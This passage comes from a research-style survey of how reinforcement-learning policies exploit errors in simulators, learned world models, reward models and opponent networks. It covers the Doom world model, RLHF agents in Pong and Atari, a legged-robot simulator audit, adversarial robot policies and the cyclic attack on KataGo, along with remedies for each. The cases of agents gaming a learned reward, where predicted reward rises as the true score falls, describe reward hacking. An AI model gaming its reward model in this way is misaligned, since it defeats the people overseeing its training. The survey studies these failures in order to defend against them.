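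One remedy that they review is domain randomisation. Instead of training in one simulator, engineers vary properties such as friction, mass and delay from episode to episode, so that the policy must do well on average over many slightly different worlds. If ξ stands for the settings of one such world, training maximises

J(π) = E_ξ[ J_ξ(π) ]

A simple calculation shows why this works against some exploits. Suppose a trick gains B points in a fraction f of the worlds and loses C points in the rest, compared with ordinary behaviour. It raises the average only if

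fB > (1 − f)C

In a single simulator where the trick works, f is 1 and any gain is enough. If the trick needs friction in a narrow range that occurs in 5 percent of the worlds, f is 0.05 and the gain must be more than 19 times the loss. A launch that works only when a foot strikes the floor at one exact speed and stiffness will usually fail this test, but a walking gait that tolerates some variation will pass.

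An exploit that often fails can still persist if its reward is large enough. The Q*bert agent began each game after a random delay of up to 30 idle actions, and its exploit worked in only 8 of 30 test games. Judging by the averages of the other two runs, the agent lost at most about 17,000 points when the exploit failed and gained nearly a million when it worked.

Randomisation also does not remove an error that every version of the simulator shares. Baker and colleagues varied the walls, the boxes and the number of players, but in every episode an agent could push itself along without touching the ground, so surfing always worked. Similarly, varying the friction of a racing track would still let the steering reverse instantly. Even if only some versions have the error, a policy with memory could learn to tell which version it is in and use the exploit only where it works.

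Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026) write in *Too Much of a Good Thing* that small differences between models can greatly affect transfer to a real robot, and that teams used to overcome this with randomisation, which made policies robust over a limited family of models. This suggests that much of what a policy gains from one exact simulator is fragile, including any exploit that needs precise settings, and that training with randomisation can remove it without anyone identifying it first.

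A policy can be fragile because it has tuned a legitimate skill too finely, so fragility alone doesn't show that most of its gains came from exploits. When Salimans and Chen made their agent repeat its previous action a quarter of the time, its average score in Montezuma's Revenge fell from 74,500 to 10,000, although nearly all of its play had been ordinary.

Too much variation can also make a policy overcautious, because it must cope with every possible floor and motor. Morgenstein and colleagues report that heavy randomisation has therefore gone out of favour, and that teams now prefer to measure the robot carefully and match one simulator to it. For the humanoid robot Apollo, they first trained a policy in an idealised simulator with no joint friction, delay or limits on motor force. They then trained a second policy to reproduce the resulting movements in a simulator they had checked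 against the real robot, and put only this second policy on the robot.

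## What happens when the simulator or the reward is learned?

Engineers can sometimes find and repair a fault in a physics engine because people wrote its equations. Usable equations for folding a shirt are hard to write, so researchers can instead train a neural network on recordings to predict what happens next, then train a policy inside this learned simulator, or world model. Similarly, when a goal is easy to recognise but hard to put into a formula, they can train a reward model to score the policy's behaviour. Where these models go wrong depends mostly on what their training data left out, and there is no faulty line of code to correct.

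### Accurate near the data

A learned simulator f usually takes a state s and an action a and predicts the next state s′. In the simplest case, training adjusts the network's weights to make the average squared error small over a set D of recorded transitions:

minimise E_D[ ‖f(s, a) − s′‖² ]

States missing from the recording add nothing to this average. The network still outputs a prediction for them, which may be sensible close to the data and arbitrary further away. A reward model has the same limitation, and so does an opponent's network, where the data are the games it trained on.

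Now let a policy train inside f. Its simulated score is its real score plus an error:

J_f(π) = J(π) + e(π)

Training raises the simulated score, which is the policy's true score plus the simulator's error, so it rewards favourable errors as much as skill. Suppose 1,000 policies are equally good in reality, and the simulator misjudges each by an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points. A policy picked at random has an expected error of zero, but the one with the highest simulated score is overrated by about 32 points on average. This happens even if the simulator is unbiased, because choosing the highest score also selects for favourable errors.

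### Fireballs that went out

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes an early, well-measured case, using a scenario from the game Doom in which the player must dodge fireballs that monsters throw across a room. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play, trained one network to compress each image into 64 numbers, and trained a second to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. An evolution strategy then adjusted the 1,088 weights of a small controller, which played entirely inside the second network. The controller's score was the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100.

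In early experiments, the controller found movements that stopped the simulated monsters from firing at all during some games. In others, it moved so that fireballs vanished as they began to form. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such policies usually visit states far from the training data, where the model is wrong. They also note that the controller could read the network's internal state, which is like giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

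The second network outputs probabilities, and a setting called the temperature controls how randomly the simulator draws from them. Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested them in the real game:

| Temperature | Average score in the learned simulator | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
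| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scores 210 in the real game, so the two controllers with nearly perfect simulated scores had learned nothing useful. Exploitation explains only part of the gap between simulated and real scores. At a temperature of 0.10, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the player did, so any policy would have scored well. Higher temperatures made exploits less reliable, much as domain randomisation does in a physics engine, but they also made the simulated game harder. The controller trained at 1.30 scored lower in the real game than the one trained at 1.15, though it took fewer risks and its scores varied less.

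### Rewards learned from comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, kept the real game and learned the reward. A person watches two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A network assigns a reward to each moment, and training fits it to the person's choices through

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / ( exp(R₁) + exp(R₂) )

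where R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards of the two clips. The agent trains on the predicted reward, and people keep comparing new clips as its behaviour changes. The same method later produced reward models for text.

Christiano and colleagues tested a reward model fitted only to comparisons collected at the beginning of training. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The agent was maximising a reward model that had learned only part of what matters in Pong from the early comparisons.

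In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) ran a more systematic test on nine games. They took the reward model from their most successful run of each game, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game, even though the reward model had already guided one agent to a good score. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse, and its predicted reward climbed while its true score collapsed. A likely reason is that the labels covered the first agent's behaviour, and the second agent behaved differently.

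Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when the reward model was frozen. When feedback continued, an annotator could mark a trick as bad once it became common. True scores still dropped temporarily in some runs, especially when the labels contained mistakes. In most of these experiments, the annotator was a program that chose the clip with the higher game score. Unlike a person, who might mistake a trick for good play, such a program cannot, so the results probably overstate how well continued feedback works.

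### A recording without a single fall

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, November 2026) provides the most detailed measurements of a learned simulator for a robot. Singh examined the Robotic World Model, a published network that predicts the motion of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. The network takes in 45 measurements of the body and joints, plus 12 joint commands, 50 times a second. The model's release included one trained simulator and a 200-second recording of the robot trotting in a physics simulator.

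Singh used this recording, in which the robot never falls, to train three new copies of the simulator, then trained a policy in each and ran the policies in a separate physics model. At most 0.2% of 512 episodes ended in a fall in the learned simulators, compared with all 80 episodes in the physics model. Singh also gave the learned simulators the true history leading up to real falls, and they predicted a fall within the next 0.2 seconds in at most 12% of cases. The part of the network that predicts the end of an episode had no examples of falls to learn from.

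The simulated states and commands of the failed policies lay 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recording than those of the original authors' policy. The ratio was 1.9 for a policy that Singh trained in the released simulator. That policy fell in 10% of its episodes, though two others trained the same way later averaged 37%. The three failed policies also had the highest simulated returns, between 3.79 and 5.13 compared with 2.07. Higher returns would be expected if training had found favourable errors, but the comparison may not be quite fair because the new simulators lacked a penalty that the released one applies.

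Singh calls the result model exploitation. Part of it could arise simply because the policy never loses reward for falling, so training does little to teach it balance, whether or not it exploits any particular error. The distances and returns suggest that this is not the full explanation. The physics model is unlikely to be the cause, because the original authors' policy fell in only one of 80 episodes under it.

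The audit covers one robot with one gait on flat ground, and nothing ran on hardware. The new simulators were trained on 7,991 transitions, about 0.13% of the 6 million reported in the original work. Singh worked alone, with AI assistance, and no independent group has reproduced the results.

### Boxes that teleport

Recent learned simulators predict video. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) trained one on 16.5 hours of recordings from a real Unitree G1 humanoid robot. The policy had to grasp a box by its handle and lift it, and its reward came from a network that classified whether each image looked like part of a demonstration.

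In one simulated episode, the policy moved the robot's hand into a lifting pose and the box jumped into its grasp. In another, the box slid towards the hand while the hand stayed at a distance. Amigo and colleagues ran the exploiting policies on the real robot and retrained the simulator on the recordings. After seven such rounds and 4.4 hours of new recordings, a policy lifted the box in 8 of 10 real attempts. A policy trained only to imitate demonstrations succeeded in 7. The comparison doesn't include a policy trained without the seven rounds, so it can't show how much they helped.

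Demonstrations, like the ANYmal recording, show few failures. A simulator trained only on expert demonstrations therefore predicts success even for actions that would fail, a fault *WorldGuide* (2026) calls success bias. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports that policies fine-tuned in a simulator built from demonstrations learned to exploit failures the simulator didn't predict, and then succeeded less often on a real robot. The paper's alternative simulator was trained on 30 hours of recordings of a robot playing with objects on its own, with many missed grasps, slips and collisions. Fine-tuning in this simulator raised real success rates by up to 65% on two tasks.

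### A task reward was enough

These policies were rewarded for surviving, pleasing an annotator, walking or lifting a box, not for making a network fail. Ha and Schmidhuber describe the fireball trick as adversarial, but by the definition used here its objective was an ordinary task reward. The cases are therefore strong evidence that a search can find off-manifold exploits without aiming at failures.

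These cases vary more in how directly they bear on on-policy reinforcement learning. The Doom controller came from an evolution strategy. Ibarz and colleagues used a method that also learns from stored past experience. Amigo and colleagues passed gradients through a second network that approximates the simulator, which gave their policy information about how each action changes the outcome that sampling alone does not provide. The Pong agent is the clearest example of on-policy learning because it learned by policy gradients from its own play.

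The cases also differ in how far training had to move the policy to take it outside the data. The Doom simulator learned from random play, so an untrained controller began roughly where the network was accurate, and selection for survival moved it away from there. The Pong agent also began with behavior like that in the clips its annotators had judged. But the ANYmal recording shows only competent trotting, and a policy with random weights would leave the recorded states within a few steps. The audit is therefore good evidence of exploitation but poor evidence that training can reach distant exploits.

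### Penalties, short runs and fresh data

One remedy charges the policy for entering unfamiliar states. Engineers train several networks, or several output layers on one shared network, and measure how much their predictions disagree. Where the data are thin, the disagreement u tends to be larger, and the policy trains on

r̃ = r − λu

where λ sets the size of the charge. The released ANYmal simulator has five output layers and uses this penalty. Singh found that their disagreement ranked prediction errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 at 100 steps, but badly understated their size. One would have to multiply it by 6.6 to match the actual errors one step ahead, and by 31 at 100 steps. No single λ can correct a factor that grows during an episode.

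The penalty can also create a new loophole. Singh trained additional simulators on 6 million transitions from the physics model, and their output layers disagreed more. In one of them, the penalties for walking exceeded the reward, so the policy learned to end episodes immediately, shortening them from 228 steps to one. Singh attributes part of this failure to two mistakes in building the simulators. For simulators that predict video, *HaWMPO* (2026) trains a separate network to score how far a predicted sequence departs from reality, and uses the score when updating the policy.

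A second remedy is to keep simulated runs short. Suppose the network predicts the next state correctly except with probability ε, and each step pays at most one point. By step t the run has gone wrong with probability at most tε, so over H steps the error in total reward is at most

ε + 2ε + … + Hε = εH(H + 1)/2

With ε at 1%, this limit is about half a point out of 10 for a ten-step run, and about 50 points out of 100 for a hundred-step run. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves more generally that there is a safe horizon within which the simulator cannot reverse the order of two policies by more than a chosen tolerance. But ε has to hold for the states the policy visits, and training changes which states those are.

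In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) start some simulated runs from recorded moments close to the critical part of a task, such as the instant before a grasp. They also collect new recordings partway through training to update the simulator. They compared their method with imitation alone and with an earlier method that treats the video model as an ordinary simulator. LIBERO is a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks, and the Franka and Piper are real robot arms.

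| Success rate | Imitation alone | Earlier video-model method | WoVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, one demonstration per task | 40.5% | 50.9% | 69.5% |
| Franka arm | 51.1% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| Piper arm | 15.5% | 18.9% | 28.9% |

The middle column shows that a policy can gain real skill in a flawed simulator even without these protections. Jiang and colleagues also used a better video model than the earlier method, so the table does not isolate the effect of shorter runs. A follow-up, *WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), divided the job of packing a phone into four stages and started simulated runs at the beginning of each. Success on a real robot rose from 30% to 75%. The method needs a separate reward for every stage because a short run cannot show whether the whole job succeeds.

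The third remedy is to collect fresh data from the current policy, which Ibarz and colleagues did for rewards and Amigo and colleagues did for video. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) explains that a fixed simulator fails most often on the states that a changed policy visits. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) therefore alternates between improving the policy and retraining the simulator, and adds recordings of near-successes so that the simulator learns to distinguish them from successes.

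But new data do not always help. Singh fine-tuned 18 copies of the released ANYmal simulator on recordings from the physics model. None of the recordings used for a copy came from policies caught exploiting it. All 18 copies became more accurate at predicting one step and eight steps ahead, but policies trained in 13 of them failed to walk. Singh does not know why. Ranking the simulators by prediction error over those short spans put them partly in reverse order of their usefulness for training policies. Ranking them by how well the original ANYmal policy followed its commands inside each one worked much better, but that test requires a policy that can already walk.

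## How do simulated robots beat opponents without playing the game?

A policy's opponent can also be a trained network, and the policy can gain by steering the game into situations that were not in the network's training. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Adversarial Policies* with simulated robots that another team had trained to compete. Some of the attacking policies won most of their games while lying on the ground.

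### The games and the attackers

The victims were policies that Bansal and colleagues at OpenAI had trained and released. They had learned by self-play for 680 to 1,360 million time steps, playing against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents. The games ran in MuJoCo, the physics engine used for hide-and-seek. Each robot observed the positions, velocities and contact forces of its own joints, and the positions of its opponent's joints.

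In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to cross a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. Kick and Defend is a penalty shoot-out between a kicker and a goalkeeper. In Sumo Humans, two humanoids wrestle in a round arena and the last one standing wins. Sumo Ants is the same contest between four-legged robots.

Gleave and colleagues froze each victim and trained an attacker from random weights for 20 million time steps, less than 3 percent of the victim's training. This took about eight hours on four processor cores. The attacker received a reward only when a game ended, positive for a win and negative for a loss or draw. It learned with PPO, as the victims had. The victims' reward was similar but included some step-by-step reward early in training.

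Gleave and colleagues' slides give win rates against one victim per game. The last column shows how often a robot won when it moved at random or stayed limp.

| Game | Normal opponent | Attacker | Random or limp robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | 47% | 86% | under 1% |
| Kick and Defend | 80% | 93% | 30–50% |
| Sumo Humans | 71% | 63% | under 1% |

*Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (Gleave, 2020) reports that in the first two games, the attacker never stood up or touched the victim. The attacker writhed on the ground with its limbs contorted, and the victim, a runner or kicker, lost control and sometimes fell over. The attacker could win while lying down because a blocker or goalkeeper wins by default if the other robot fails.

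A sumo wrestler that falls loses at once, so the sumo attackers learned to kneel in the middle of the arena. In 88 percent of games, one victim fell over while trying to tackle the kneeling robot. Against the other two victims, the attackers won less often than normal opponents did. Bansal's team had counted the game as a draw if a wrestler fell before its opponent touched it, but Gleave and colleagues changed the rule so that the fallen wrestler lost.

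You Shall Not Pass gives the clearest result, but the release contained only one runner for that game. A different team later trained new victims by self-play in the same games (*PATROL*, Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2023). The same kind of attack again won more often on average than the victims' usual opponents, so the weakness was not limited to one released network.

### Why did the victims fall?

If the attacker was winning by getting in the way, the runner would need to see the attacker. Gleave and colleagues therefore blinded the runner to its opponent by replacing the attacker's joint positions in the runner's input with constant values typical of the start of a game. They left the runner's network and the attacker unchanged.

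| Blocker's win rate in You Shall Not Pass | Against the normal runner | Against the blinded runner |
|---|---|---|
| Normal blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Attacker | 86% | 1% |

Blinding the runner made it worse against a normal blocker but almost unbeatable against the attacker. This is strong evidence that the attacker won by affecting what the runner saw. The results also form a cycle: the attacker beats the normal runner, which narrowly beats the normal blocker, which beats the blinded runner, which beats the attacker. No ranking by skill can fit these results, and proofs that self-play converges usually assume something like one.

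In a second test, Gleave and colleagues recorded 128 activations, the outputs of units inside a victim's network, at each of 20,000 time steps against each opponent. They fitted a mixture of 20 bell-shaped distributions to the activations from games against one normal opponent, then calculated how likely the activations from other games were. Activations were least likely against the attacker and slightly more likely against a robot moving at random. Against other normal opponents, they were almost as likely as new data from the first opponent, except in Sumo Humans, where they were as unlikely as against the random robot.

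Unusual activations alone can't explain the defeats. The random robot produced activations nearly as unusual as the attacker's, yet it won under 1 percent of games in You Shall Not Pass. The victims could evidently cope with most strange postures, but the attacker had found particular ones they couldn't handle. Gleave said on the AXRP podcast that the victims also withstood random pushes when OpenAI tested them.

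Gleave's best guess is that the victims had learned to react to useful cues in an opponent's posture. A kicker might learn to step one way when the goalkeeper leans the other. If the goalkeeper exaggerates the lean far beyond anything in normal play, the kicker may react so strongly that it loses its balance. Nobody has confirmed this by tracing the response through the network.

Gleave describes the attackers' postures as "on the manifold of naturally occurring data" because a simulated body can adopt them, whereas an image with altered pixels may not match any real scene. But the postures were far outside what the victims had encountered in training, and the victims played badly against them. The attack is therefore an off-manifold exploit of the opponent's network, though nothing suggests that the physics engine was wrong.

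The third test compared the two kinds of sumo. A humanoid's joint positions give its opponent 24 numbers to observe, while an ant's give 15. If the attack works by sending misleading observations, a humanoid should have more ways to mislead its opponent than an ant does. Attackers won 87, 63 and 44 percent of games against the three humanoid victims in this comparison, but at most 12 percent against any ant. However, ants are also much harder to unbalance, because they have four legs and a low centre of mass. Filan suggested setting an ant against a humanoid, which would separate the two explanations.

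Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, came closer to separating them. In their version of the game Simple Push, one player knows which of two landmarks is the target, and the other has to work it out from the first player's movements. The usual attack found no successful policy. They then let each player send the other one of 50 meaningless symbols at each step. The symbols didn't affect movement or reward, and an ideal player would ignore them. Attacks now succeeded with 50 symbols and with 100, but not with 10. Balance plays no part in this game, so the result supports the idea that extra observations create weaknesses.

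### Retraining the victims

Gleave and colleagues tried to repair the runner by training it for another 20 million time steps, with half of its games against the attacker and half against a normal blocker. The attacker's win rate fell from 86 to 11 percent, and the runner did only slightly worse against the normal blocker. They then trained a new attacker against the repaired runner, and the new attacker won 88 percent of games.

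The new attacker tripped the runner instead of flailing. Gleave takes this as a sign that the repaired runner was meaningfully more robust, which is plausible because tripping is much closer to real blocking. But the repair did not reduce how often a new attacker could win.

Guo and colleagues found that when this cycle was repeated many times, training failed to settle down even in simple games, and the resulting policies remained vulnerable. *Defending against adversarial policies* describes this kind of alternating training as a search for a local Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies that neither side can improve on with small changes to its own.

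Czempin and Gleave instead trained a victim against many opponents at once, each starting from different random weights. In Laser Tag, a game on a grid, attackers needed almost twice as many time steps to beat a victim trained against 80 opponents as to beat one trained by self-play. Training that victim took about 80 times as much computation. Attackers that kept training eventually beat the 80-opponent victim on average, while their results against the self-play victims got worse. In Simple Push, training against two opponents protected the victim as well as training against 16.

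PATROL searches for a global Nash equilibrium. Let V(π₁, π₂) be the first player's expected total reward when the players use policies π₁ and π₂. In a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium (π₁\*, π₂\*) satisfies

V(π₁, π₂\*) ≤ V(π₁\*, π₂\*) ≤ V(π₁\*, π₂)

The right-hand inequality means no attacker π₂ can hold the first player below the score it already gets against π₂\*. Guo and colleagues trained two policies for each side and tested the method in the robot games, a table-tennis simulation and StarCraft II. In all of them, the attack used by Gleave and colleagues did no better on average than the victim's original opponent. The proof applies in the limit of unlimited training, so the evidence that any actual policy is robust is that the attacks tried so far have failed.

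The theory also covers only two players with opposed interests. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which studies attacks in games with more participants, notes that PATROL's design limits its use in those games. For such games, *SUB-PLAY* (2024) suggests that a defender keep a pool of different policies. The paper's attacks became less effective when the attacker could train against only a third of the pool, while fine-tuning the victim gave limited protection.

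The problem remains unsolved for more complex contests. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training PPO attackers to convergence against frozen players of the fighting game Street Fighter. The existing competitive training methods it compared had difficulty learning strategies that such attackers could not exploit.

### Was this ordinary reinforcement learning?

Once the victim is frozen, the attacker faces a single-player problem. Suppose T gives the next state in the two-player game from the current state s and both players' actions. The attacker chooses a, and the frozen policy π_v supplies the victim's action a_v. The rule that determines the attacker's next state is then

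T_α(s, a) = T(s, a, a_v), with a_v drawn from π_v(· | s)

The victim is part of the attacker's transition function, T_α, like gravity or the friction of the floor. PPO has no access to the victim's weights and no gradient showing which posture would make it fail. *Red Teaming with Mind Reading* (Casper, Killian and colleagues, 2022) compares the method to searching for a classifier's errors by trying inputs without using gradients. In a simulated football game, attackers that could also see the victim's internal activations did as well after 5 million time steps as ordinary attackers did after 50 million. Gleave's attackers succeeded without any information about the victim's network.

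The reward had no term for confusing the runner or making it fall. The attackers were trained to stop the runner, just as normal blockers were. Other researchers have since used rewards that target the victim more directly. Guo and colleagues describe one that adds a bonus for changing what the victim does from what it would do if the attacker were absent. They regard plain PPO as a method for training normal players that gives little guidance towards an opponent's weaknesses. On this reading, the attackers were trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on a task reward, so they are a counterexample to the assumption that off-manifold exploits are found only by searching for failures.

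The search can also fairly be called adversarial. The researchers chose a particular victim, froze it and rewarded a second policy for defeating it. Gleave compares the victim's position to playing chess repeatedly with amnesia against someone who remembers every game. The researchers tuned the training settings with a random search of 100 samples and reported the best of five attackers for each victim. Training a best response to a fixed player is a search for weaknesses, and *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), about a program that plays Liar's Poker, calls it a standard way to measure how exploitable that player is.

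As in other contests, the reward alone does not explain the exploit, because the normal opponents had trained on much the same reward for hundreds of millions of time steps without learning to win from the ground. Gleave told Filan that when the team continued training a normal opponent against the frozen victim, the opponent did not improve. Only attackers that started from random weights found the trick. Freezing the victim was therefore not enough, and a competent starting policy seems to have kept the search near ordinary play, as the sampling argument predicts.

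Freezing probably still mattered, because a victim that keeps learning can adapt. The runner needed only 20 million time steps of retraining to become robust to its first attacker. But people also freeze networks for reasons unrelated to attacks. Gleave and colleagues note that engineers of safety-critical systems normally validate a policy and then freeze it, and in their slides they describe a reinforcement learning algorithm that optimises a reward model as an adversary for that model. A policy trained in either setting could face the same conditions as the attackers, even if its designers only wanted it to do well. Casper and colleagues add that two earlier teams came across such adversaries unintentionally in ordinary competitive training, and had to rotate the players to keep agents from overfitting to one opponent.

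The robots are good evidence that reinforcement learning can find off-manifold exploits without gradients through the target or a special attack algorithm. They are weaker evidence that it does so when nobody is looking for failures, because the researchers were looking for them in this case.

Training also moved the attackers less far from their starting behavior than the strange videos suggest. A humanoid with random weights falls over almost immediately, so the attackers were on the ground from the start of training and never had to unlearn walking. In Kick and Defend, even limp or random robots won a large share of games. You Shall Not Pass required a longer search because random movement won under 1 percent of games, but a policy that wins one game in 200 still has successes to learn from. Gleave had not expected training to work with such a sparse reward, and credits Michael Dennis,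 a co-author, with persisting.

All the victims in the original experiments chose their actions directly from a network's output. Gleave expected the attack to be much harder against a program that looks several moves ahead, as the strongest Go programs do, because the attacker would have to make it choose a bad move even after it had calculated the consequences.

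## Why did self-play in Go miss a weakness that a trained attacker found?

Gleave's prediction about look-ahead soon had a proper test in KataGo, a free Go program that David Wu published in 2019. KataGo searches many moves ahead and plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained two attackers that beat it, although a novice can beat either one.

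### The rules that matter

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When a player fills the last liberty of an enemy group, the group comes off the board. The superko rule forbids any move that would recreate an earlier whole-board position.

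A player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Under Tromp-Taylor, the computer rules that Wang and colleagues used, players score a point for each of their stones and for each empty point in an area that only their stones border. Before scoring, human players agree which stranded stones are "dead" and remove them. The computer rules instead clear stranded stones only from territory that its owner could not lose even by passing for the rest of the game. Anywhere else, one stray enemy stone can make a large empty area worth no points.

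### How KataGo trains

For any position, KataGo's network gives a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. A tree search uses both. On each visit, the search walks down through possible continuations until it reaches a position it hasn't explored, and the network evaluates that position. Where it is the searching player's turn, the walk takes the move c with the highest value of

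V̄(c) + α · P(c) · √n / (1 + n_c)

Here V̄(c) is the average estimate over the positions already explored after c, P(c) is the network's probability for c, and α is a constant. The number of positions explored below the current one is n, and n_c is the number of those reached through c. The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far, and the second favours moves with a high P(c) that the search has seldom tried. KataGo then usually plays the move with the most visits.

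Training on self-play games adjusts the network's move probabilities to match the search's choices, and its win estimate to match the game's result. The improved network then guides a better search. By mid-2022, KataGo's strongest network had trained on about 57 million games. Wang and colleagues estimate that this took at least 15,881 GPU-days, or over 43 years on a single V100. They also estimate that the network plays like a weak professional when it doesn't search, and better than any human when it searches with more than 128 visits per move.

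KataGo learns nearly everything from positions reached in its own play. It is not strictly an on-policy learner, though, because its search evaluates moves it never plays and its training data include somewhat older games.

### Training an attacker

Wang and colleagues froze KataGo and trained a much smaller network to beat it, using KataGo's own training method with several changes. The attacker played against the frozen KataGo instead of a copy of itself, and it trained only on its own moves because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

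The attacker's search also differed from the search used in self-play. In self-play, a program can predict its opponent's replies with its own network, because both players use the same one. The attacker instead predicted KataGo's replies with KataGo's network, drawing each reply from that network's move probabilities. This requires the ability to run the victim's network on any position, which anyone with a copy of an open-source program has. The attacker had no access to the network's weights or gradients. The method underestimates a victim that searches, because it predicts the move KataGo would make without looking ahead. A version that also simulates the victim's search takes far more computation.

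Wang and colleagues started the attacker from random weights. They had ruled out copying the victim's weights, and they also expected a random start to encourage exploration for weaknesses, whereas a strong start might just produce a stronger Go player. But a random player loses almost every game to KataGo. KataGo's training method reduces this problem because the attacker's network also learns to predict details such as who will own each point at the end, so it can learn even from lost games.

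A curriculum also helped. The attacker first played against an old checkpoint, a copy of KataGo saved earlier in its training, and moved to a later one once it won more than half its games. After the second attacker reached the newest network, it also played against KataGo with increasing amounts of search, up to 131,072 visits per move.

According to Wang and colleagues, Timbers and colleagues used a similar method on a private replica of AlphaZero, the program whose training method KataGo follows. Their attacker won 90 percent of games when the replica played without search and 65 percent when the replica used 800 visits.

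### Passing too early

The first attacker trained for 20.4 GPU-days, or 0.13 percent of the compute used to train KataGo, and won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo without search. It secured one corner and left stones scattered over the rest of the board, which KataGo dominated. KataGo passed, the attacker passed in reply, and the game ended. KataGo scored nothing for its large areas because the stray stones bordered them.

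Wang and colleagues reject the objection that KataGo won by human standards and lost only on a technicality. They had turned off its optional features for human-style scoring, its network receives the scoring rules as an input, and it had trained under essentially these rules at least as often as under any others. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, its network always gave it a better than 99.5 percent chance of winning, by 134.5 points on average, when it was one move from losing by about 86. This is an off-manifold exploit because the network was badly wrong about the game it was playing.

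The exploit was also very close to how a complete beginner plays. Wang and colleagues tested some simple scripted players, and one that chose random legal points as near the edge of the board as possible won 45 percent of games when KataGo played Black without search. The older checkpoint that the attacker first faced in training lost every game to a script that made random legal moves. An attacker with random weights therefore began training very close to the exploit, while KataGo, playing against itself, had long since stopped making moves that bad.

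The passing trick was easy to stop. It no longer worked once KataGo used 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues also wrote a rule that stops KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 test games.

### A ring of stones

They trained a second attacker against KataGo with this rule in force. Training took 2,223 GPU-days, which they estimate was at most 14 percent of the compute used to train KataGo, and produced what they call the cyclic attack.

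The attacker places a small group in one quarter of the board, where it looks dead. KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a ring. Over the next hundred moves or more, the attacker encloses the ring from outside, then fills its last liberties and captures it. Until late in the game, KataGo could save the ring with moves that a human with a few months' experience might find. But its estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99 percent for most of the game, and often collapses only one move before the capture.

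The attacker used 600 visits per move in these tests, which were against KataGo without the passing rule:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At ten million visits, a move takes more than an hour on a powerful home computer. Wang and colleagues also took five games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move and returned to the last position in each where it could still have won. With a billion visits, KataGo still chose a losing move in all five. Gleave was right that search makes an attack harder. Most of the attacker's compute went into games against a searching KataGo, so the attacker used up to 14 percent of KataGo's compute but played less than 2 percent as many games. However, no practical amount of search prevented the attack.

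Wu suggests that information about liberties travels round the ring inside the network, so the network counts the same liberties several times and rates the ring as very safe. Nobody has confirmed this, but there is good evidence that the ring shape itself causes the error. Wang and colleagues changed the colour of one stone, which broke the ring but didn't change the best moves or the safety of any group. Many KataGo checkpoints evaluated the two positions very differently.

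The attacker learned this strategy in stages. A Go expert on the team reviewed games from throughout its training. After about 220 million training steps, the attacker was beating a version of KataGo that played without search by luring it into forming large groups with few liberties, only some of which were rings. By about 270 million steps, the attacker relied mostly on rings but still struggled against KataGo with search. It began to beat KataGo with search consistently only near 500 million steps, after it started building traps in which KataGo's fatal mistake came several moves before the capture.

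### Weak players with a strong trick

A novice on the team beat both attackers. The team also put the cyclic attacker on a public Go server for a month, where it played over 2,300 games and ranked at about 17 kyu, a novice's level. As with the robots, no single ranking by skill fits these results, because the attackers beat KataGo, KataGo beats novices, and a novice beat the attackers. Wang and colleagues deliberately looked for such a cycle, because a program that beat KataGo by playing better Go would not have shown that KataGo had a particular weakness.

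Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the cyclic attack from the game records and used it without computer help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on the same server, and won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes the strategy as simple enough for an amateur to copy.

Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat these programs. People have also used the cyclic attack successfully against the programs FineArt and Sai.

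### Three defences

In December 2022 Wu began starting 0.08 percent of KataGo's self-play games from positions that contained rings. Five months later, the original attacker won none of 400 games against KataGo with 1,600 visits. But when Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the new networks, it won 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits.

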